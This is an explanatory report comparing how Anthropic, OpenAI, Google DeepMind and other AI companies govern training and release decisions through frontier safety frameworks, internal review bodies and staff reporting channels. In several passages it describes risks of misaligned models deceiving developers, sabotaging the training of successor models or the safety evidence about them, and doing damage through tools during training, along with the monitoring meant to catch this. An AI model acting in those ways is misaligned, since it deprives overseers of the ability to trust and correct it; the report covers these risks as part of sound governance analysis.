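# How Frontier AI Companies Govern Training and Release Decisions

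## What is a frontier safety framework, and which decisions does it cover?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. All three have much the same purpose, which is to settle in advance which tests, protections and approvals are required before the company develops a powerful model further or releases it.

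Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first of these documents, sets a high bar for "severe" risks. It covers only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Other company policies cover bias, misinformation and customer privacy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. The dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others, such as large-scale manipulation or a model that deceives its developers.

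### The decisions in a model's life

A model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Engineers do this in training runs, each a continuous process on a computing cluster. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. After training, the company's staff start using the model, and then customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this process into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Dividing it into six decisions is more useful here, because what a company can still undo changes at nearly every one.

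When a company starts pretraining, it has committed little beyond money and computing time, and it can still stop the run and delete the weights. Nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so the company has to forecast its abilities or test partly trained versions along the way. In 2023 Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come "from merely possessing" one. The danger at this stage is of the second kind, because a thief could copy the weights or the model could escape during internal use. A company can't recall a stolen copy, so Anthropic promised to have its protections for the weights ready before it trained a model of the next danger level, well before deciding whether to sell it.

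A large RL run is a separate decision because it can change what a model can do without any new pretraining. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has the same base model as its predecessor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the gains to much longer post-training, the training that follows pretraining. A model also runs code and uses tools during RL, so it can do damage before it is released. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Engineers can halt a run and go back to an earlier saved version, but this doesn't reverse what the model has done to computers outside its test environment. By late September, OpenAI was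 arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier RL run continues.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often comes before any public release, and outsiders may not know of it. The company can switch the model off, but the model's work is harder to remove, since by then it may have written code that other systems depend on or helped to train its replacement. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a related threat, that a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, periodic accounts of the risks of all its covered models and why it judges those risks acceptable. The reports include internal models that pose significantly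 greater risks of this kind than earlier models did. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model has reached this point, it allows itself 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so heavy internal use may begin before outsiders read anything. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies by outside experts, recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use rather than after.

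Next, a company may give a limited group of outsiders access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The company knows who its users are and can cut off any of them, though users keep whatever they have already obtained from the model. Some of these outsiders also do red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that faults are found before others exploit them.

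At general release, anyone who signs up can use the model, and the developer normally publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. How far the company can withdraw the model after that depends on the form of release. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains that users can download and modify an open-weight model, while the closed-weight models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stay with the companies. A company can therefore withdraw a closed model after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

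A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so publication is the last decision the developer fully controls. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government bodies UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's hacking ability was well below that of the newest frontier models, but that its safeguards failed to stop it from assisting with attacks. On the day the weights were due, Callahan (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that people who ran their own copy would have none of the guardrails on Moonshot's servers.

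A closed model can keep changing after release. The company may retrain it, change its filters, widen access or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can raise the risk even if the product keeps the same name. Anthropic allowed for part of this in 2023 by counting a model as dangerous if further training, at less than 1% of the total training cost, would make it so. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to keep the protections described in a Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy departures from them. A company can reverse most changes of this kind, but not the harm they cause in the meantime.

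### If a model can do X, safeguard Y comes first

Most frameworks promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. X is a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability. Y can be any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, or protecting the weights. This approach is attractive because a company doesn't have to apply precautions meant for a dangerous model to today's harmless one, and people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Publishing the condition also puts pressure on the company to build Y early, and Anthropic counts that pressure as a past success of its own policy.

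In September 2023 Anthropic applied the idea by defining AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a fixed set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to secure the model's weights well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and hold back deployment until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. If it could not meet its requirements in time, it would pause training, delay release, or both. Anthropic admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it", since it had not yet defined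 level 4.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December and used scores instead of levels. Staff were to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy), both without safeguards and with them. The score with safeguards measured the remaining, or residual, risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its residual risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* describes two oversight bodies. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, reviews test results and recommends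 safeguards to management. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release.

For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and began requiring extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. It confirmed the rating more than three weeks later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. This was the first Critical rating OpenAI had given. It meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

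Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Some companies commit less firmly than others to what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for stopping a planned release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. Companies also differ over marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out relaxing its safety levels merely because rivals' models were dangerous too. It now allows such comparisons, but requires higher-level approval when they play a major role.

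### Who has a framework

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, the American start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

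The largest American developers all have frameworks in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July and is the newest in METR's *Published company policies*. In September, OpenAI was applying its 2025 framework to Astra, although it had promised to revise it. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to early June, also found published frameworks at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. xAI's is a doubtful case, because the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

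The same review found no published framework at Mistral, the leading French developer, or at three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had promised one in Seoul, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among the signatories that had yet to publish. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), though DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. Moonshot is also not among the twelve companies METR lists with published policies. The exception in China is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026)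 has since applied that framework in a broad risk assessment, but the framework does not bind the companies that make China's leading models.

A company without a framework can still act cautiously. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But without a published policy, outsiders could not know beforehand that hacking ability would trigger a delay, or what finding would have made the delay permanent. A framework is supposed to give outsiders this information.

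A framework may not bind its company firmly, because most of these documents began as voluntary promises and the company that wrote one can amend it. Anthropic still describes its policy as "our voluntary framework" and has issued nine versions of it since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from Anthropic's investors that helps choose the board and receives briefings on risk. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that all of them provide for updates.

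Companies have used this freedom to rewrite central commitments, and lawmakers have begun to limit it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observed that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI addresses the new laws in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

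## What must be shown before training continues or a model is released?

Of the three leading American developers, OpenAI has the oldest rules, dating from April 2025. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, and Anthropic published version 3.4 of its policy in July. When OpenAI wrote its rules, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it did. Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, while Astra's rating was still provisional, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. Six weeks later it was still working on a framework for its training safeguards. In November OpenAI described how it manages risk from research to release, but no revised Preparedness Framework seems to have come out by early December. The 2025 text is therefore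 the current one, along with some requirements OpenAI has announced in separate posts.

### The abilities that trigger safeguards

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). An area must meet five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. There must be a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because it didn't fit these criteria, but a separate document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties has a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

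Each area has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make a biological threat from start to finish by itself when connected to the right equipment. A High model needs appropriate security controls while OpenAI is developing it and sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

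In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the help of tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets from beginning to end.

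A High model can already automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The line between High and Critical therefore depends on words such as "many", "novel" and "hardened", which OpenAI does not quantify. OpenAI's description of Astra in September matches the condition on zero-day exploits. In the expert tests OpenAI described in its announcement, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. That is strong evidence of skill, but OpenAI still had to infer that Astra could do the same to many critical systems.

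A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google therefore has to estimate what attackers would do with the model, while OpenAI can look mainly at what the model did in a test. Google's approach is closer to what people care about but harder for outsiders to check, because careful analysts could disagree about what attackers would do. Google has similar thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, on an exploratory basis, for harmful manipulation. In April it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

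Anthropic's scaling policy has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One is for models that can help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other is for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, when a company relies on those systems so heavily that sabotage would raise the odds of a global catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research. A model with Astra's hacking ability would not cross any of these thresholds through that ability alone. Anthropic does restrict access to its most capable cyber models, as OpenAI does, but no threshold in its scaling policy requires it to.

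### When AI speeds up AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that accelerates its own development. Anthropic explains the concern most directly, saying that if AI progress sped up enough, every other threat on its list could develop very quickly.

Anthropic will consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would also cross the threshold. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

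Doubling is a more demanding test than it sounds, because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for an effective scale-up of 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubled progress means two such years of progress in one year, which is a scale-up of about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

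Automated researchers would probably improve algorithms sooner than they could build data centres. If computing power still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). A company whose researchers got twice as much done could fall well short of this, and Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

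In July Anthropic also decided that AI tools would not count as causing dramatic acceleration if they were merely keeping progress steady. This applies even if progress would have slowed sharply without them, for example because the easy ideas had run out, and Anthropic therefore estimated that AI was making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason is that such a trend might continue, with the slowdown from other causes cancelling out the gains from AI. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it means that AI could do a very large share of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not replace the whole research staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

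For OpenAI, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and a fifth of that time would be about four weeks. The company would have to sustain this pace for several months, so it calls the speed test a lagging indicator. OpenAI's fivefold threshold is closer to Anthropic's twofold than it sounds, because OpenAI measures from 2024 and any acceleration since then already counts towards the five. A model reaches the far lower High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would, again compared with 2024. OpenAI lists only security controls as safeguards for this level.

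Google DeepMind has two thresholds and gives no multiple for either. The lower one is for models whose use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. The higher one is for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

### The evidence each company requires

At OpenAI, staff first compile a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests, and internal reviewers decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report must describe each way the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

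OpenAI lists several arguments it could make in such a report. For malicious users, it could argue that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it could argue that the model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own. If the model can, OpenAI would have to argue that it has good values or reliably follows instructions, that human and AI overseers would stop it, or that the system gives it no means of doing harm. Inability is probably the simplest of these to test, but OpenAI can no longer claim it for a model as capable as Astra. It based its September case for Astra on the model's refusals and behaviour in tests, along with filters, monitoring and restricted access.

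Google DeepMind requires an assessment of residual risk for a model that has reached any of its thresholds, and also requires a safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Google can consider how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. For misuse risks, it can also consider what other companies' models already offer. The release goes ahead if the responsible internal body finds the added likelihood of harm acceptable. Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

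Anthropic also calls for a "strong argument" for safety, but mostly as a recommendation to the whole industry. For each threshold, its policy lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and separate recommendations for every frontier developer. Anthropic aspires to meet these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it thinks that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might set the pace.

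The two columns differ most on automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should also cover the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth level of the research organisation RAND's security scale.

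Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is a list of projects. It will complete ambitious research into new kinds of security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test its models' alignment. It will also build an internal red team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do, and publish the results. Some of this useful work goes well beyond what the other two companies promise, but Anthropic could finish all of it and still be unable to show that a state couldn't steal the model.

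For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match what it recommends to the industry. It promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, including filters at least as robust as the first it installed. It expects to meet its recommendation but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause. Anthropic has replaced that commitment with a requirement to explain in its Risk Reports how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no maximum level of risk, and Anthropic can release a new model before the next report. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis.

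### Rules for training, internal use and release

The companies differ most on what they allow before release. This table gives the main rule for each stage once a model has crossed a threshold.

| Company | Further training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: security controls. Critical: sufficient safeguards, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they are | High in cybersecurity: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
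| Google DeepMind | Security for the weights only | Security for the weights; for AI research and misalignment risks, acceptable residual risk before high-risk use | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at a Critical Capability Level |
| Anthropic | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable; existing protections against chemical and biological misuse |

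Only OpenAI makes further training depend on safeguards against the model itself. Google DeepMind explicitly makes measures such as monitoring and alignment training a condition for external release, and in some cases for internal use, but "not further development". Google could therefore keep training a model that had become able to automate AI research, provided it judged the weights secure enough. This would be reasonable if theft were the only danger during training, but a model that uses tools in reinforcement learning can also do damage itself. Google's rules would cover that danger only if Google treated the training run as a high-risk internal deployment.

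Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider" a pause.

OpenAI has gone further in practice than its 2025 framework requires. In August it made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that Sol is a High model, so this safeguard applies during training to models below the Critical threshold. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post and could withdraw it without amending the framework.

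Outside these three companies, a published framework may restrict very little. METR lists frameworks from several other companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no link between xAI's thresholds and its release decisions, so an xAI model that crossed a threshold could still be released.

### Which clauses bind

Some clauses are firm duties, meaning that an employee with the right access could check whether the company had complied. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. OpenAI must put every covered model through its automated tests before deployment. Google DeepMind must review a safety case before the general release of a model at a Critical Capability Level. Nearly all such duties concern procedure, and a company could fulfill them all and still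 release a dangerous model.

Other clauses state aims. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its security and safeguards, which it calls "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself. Its recommendations to the industry are also aims. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published on the day of Anthropic's February rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. OpenAI's intention to update its framework before any model became Critical was also an aim, so the company broke no rule when Astra became Critical first. Google recommends RAND's fourth level for models that could automate its AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

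The decision to release a model usually depends on judgement. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google must bring it to an "acceptable level". Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants precautions to balance safety with innovation. It can accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends if it considers the level adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. It can also publish the weights if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement, but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

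Coggins and colleagues argued in 2025 that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any particular mitigation. Much of the wording supports them. OpenAI says its example safeguards are illustrative, not "a definitive checklist", so it could replace a filter with monitoring, or monitoring with restricted access, and still comply. Its leaders can also reject recommendations from the internal group that reviews safeguards.

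Coggins and colleagues are right about individual measures, but OpenAI's framework still promises a result. A High model "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, so OpenAI would break its own rule if it released one with no safeguards. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

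Nobody can tell how well the safeguards have to work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replied that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This seems the more serious objection. A company can have good reasons for not naming its filters two years in advance, since better ones may come along. But it could still state how often a safeguard may fail or how confident its reviewers must be, and the main text of the framework gives no figure for either.

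The same weakness affects the strictest rule in any of the three frameworks. For each kind of Critical capability, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule appears in a column headed "guidelines", and taken literally it lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. A separate clause requires those safeguards to work well enough during development, but OpenAI judges what is enough. When it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for the most dangerous kinds of hacking, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI may regard this as the missing Critical standard, although it did not present it as one. If so, OpenAI wrote the standard while already developing the model,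 and then decided for itself that the model met it.

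## How does internal review work, and who signs off?

Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision about a model like Astra. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Before the decision, experts at both companies review the model in several rounds. They can ask for more tests, recommend stronger safeguards and put their objections in writing, but they can't block a release.

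### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, a review begins when a planned release has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risk. An agent that only staff will use also needs a review if it is a large enough advance. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides when it is unclear whether a review is needed.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first receives the Capabilities Report, which includes any reasons for doubting the test results. After considering both the scores and the quality of the tests, the SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reads the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards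 work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The SAG sends its recommendation and reasons to management, which can accept or reject them. Management can also decide without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". This prevents the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review, but it also lets management go ahead without hearing an objection it expects. Management appoints the SAG's members for renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members know that OpenAI could drop them for objecting too often, though it may never have done so.

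OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for it, and any employee can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI publishes the scope and results of the tests, its reasons for releasing the model and, for a model past the High threshold, a description of the safeguards. It doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so management could overrule the group without the public finding out.

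New laws in California and the European Union have increased the documentation companies produce. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and to listing foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The list gives later reviewers something specific to check. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee these risks.

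For training runs, OpenAI has proposed giving some reviewers more power than the SAG has. Its September guidelines on safety cases for RL runs call for review by several senior leaders. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, these include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them should be able to veto the run. The SAG has no such veto, because management can release a model even if the entire group objects. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. However, everyone with a veto would be a senior manager, and OpenAI was only beginning to put the guidelines into practice.

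### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the RSO

Anthropic's scaling policy builds review around the Risk Report. Company experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report and these criticisms, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or deploy models. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose approval they need only if marginal risk played a major role.

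An objection from an ordinary employee therefore has a better chance of reaching the board at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the SSC may have to ask for it. But Anthropic's board normally sees the criticism after the executives have decided. Anthropic doesn't require the executives to answer their critics, and it doesn't promise to publish the criticisms. It does publish the report, says where it has removed material, and tries to explain each removal briefly.

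The reports come out only every three to six months, so they can't serve as the approval for each new model. The RSO has a separate duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure that the safety work has enough resources. When the policy's wording is unclear, the RSO decides what it means, so the same person can interpret a rule and then decide that a model satisfies it.

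Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became RSO in October 2024. A chief executive would find a co-founder harder to ignore than a junior compliance officer, but a co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Since the two make the decision together, the RSO may have a veto in practice, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

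### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so senior executives take part in the review here as well. Google publishes model cards with its test results, but it doesn't appear to publish the councils' recommendations or any dissent within them. It has also explained much less than OpenAI about what happens when a reviewer objects.

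Meta's 2025 framework describes a similar sequence but doesn't name the people involved. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from a multidisciplinary group where necessary. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. xAI's 2025 framework assigns employees responsibility for particular risks but doesn't describe a council like Google's or a sequence of approvals, so outsiders can't tell who must sign off on a model.

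### How staff can raise concerns

Employees at Anthropic can report a suspected breach of the scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, correct any breach and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so managers can't dismiss a complaint without the board knowing about it. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

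This channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, which sets no maximum level of risk. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release, but can't point to a step that Anthropic skipped, has no breach to report. The employee's best option is to criticise the draft Risk Report before the chief executive and the RSO approve it.

Access to the full reports has narrowed. Until July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the other staff with that clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because it is growing and because some facts may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely.

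It would still be hard to mislead 200 people. They can compare the full report with the public one and complain if the redactions hide something a safety researcher would need to know. Anthropic must get an outside review if the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the LTBT agrees with the complaint and the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research. But the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic picks the 200, and a group of mostly managers would be a weaker check than one that included sceptics.

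Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid someone from criticising a company, on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone whose agreement contains such a clause may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The permission to disclose it matters because OpenAI's exit agreements contained such clauses and threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024 after press reports exposed it. The duty of confidentiality still applies at Anthropic, so a former employee can say publicly that a model is dangerous but may not be free to reveal the test result that shows it.

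OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, or a problem with how the company carries it out, through its Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and correct the problems it confirms. The framework contains no promise of anonymity, protection from retaliation or regular updates to the board, so those would have to come from the separate policy or the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires all large frontier developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

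### The executives' conflict of interest

A chief executive who approves models also has to bring in revenue. Delaying a release costs money immediately, while the harm the delay prevents may never become visible. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work sometimes requires sacrifices and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

OpenAI has had several public disputes of this kind. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher who quit over the company's advertising strategy, which she thought could lead to manipulating users. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". These cases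 show that staff have disagreed with management over products that make money, but they are weak evidence about the safety framework. Advertising and adult content fall outside the severe risks it covers, so the SAG would have had no formal reason to review either.

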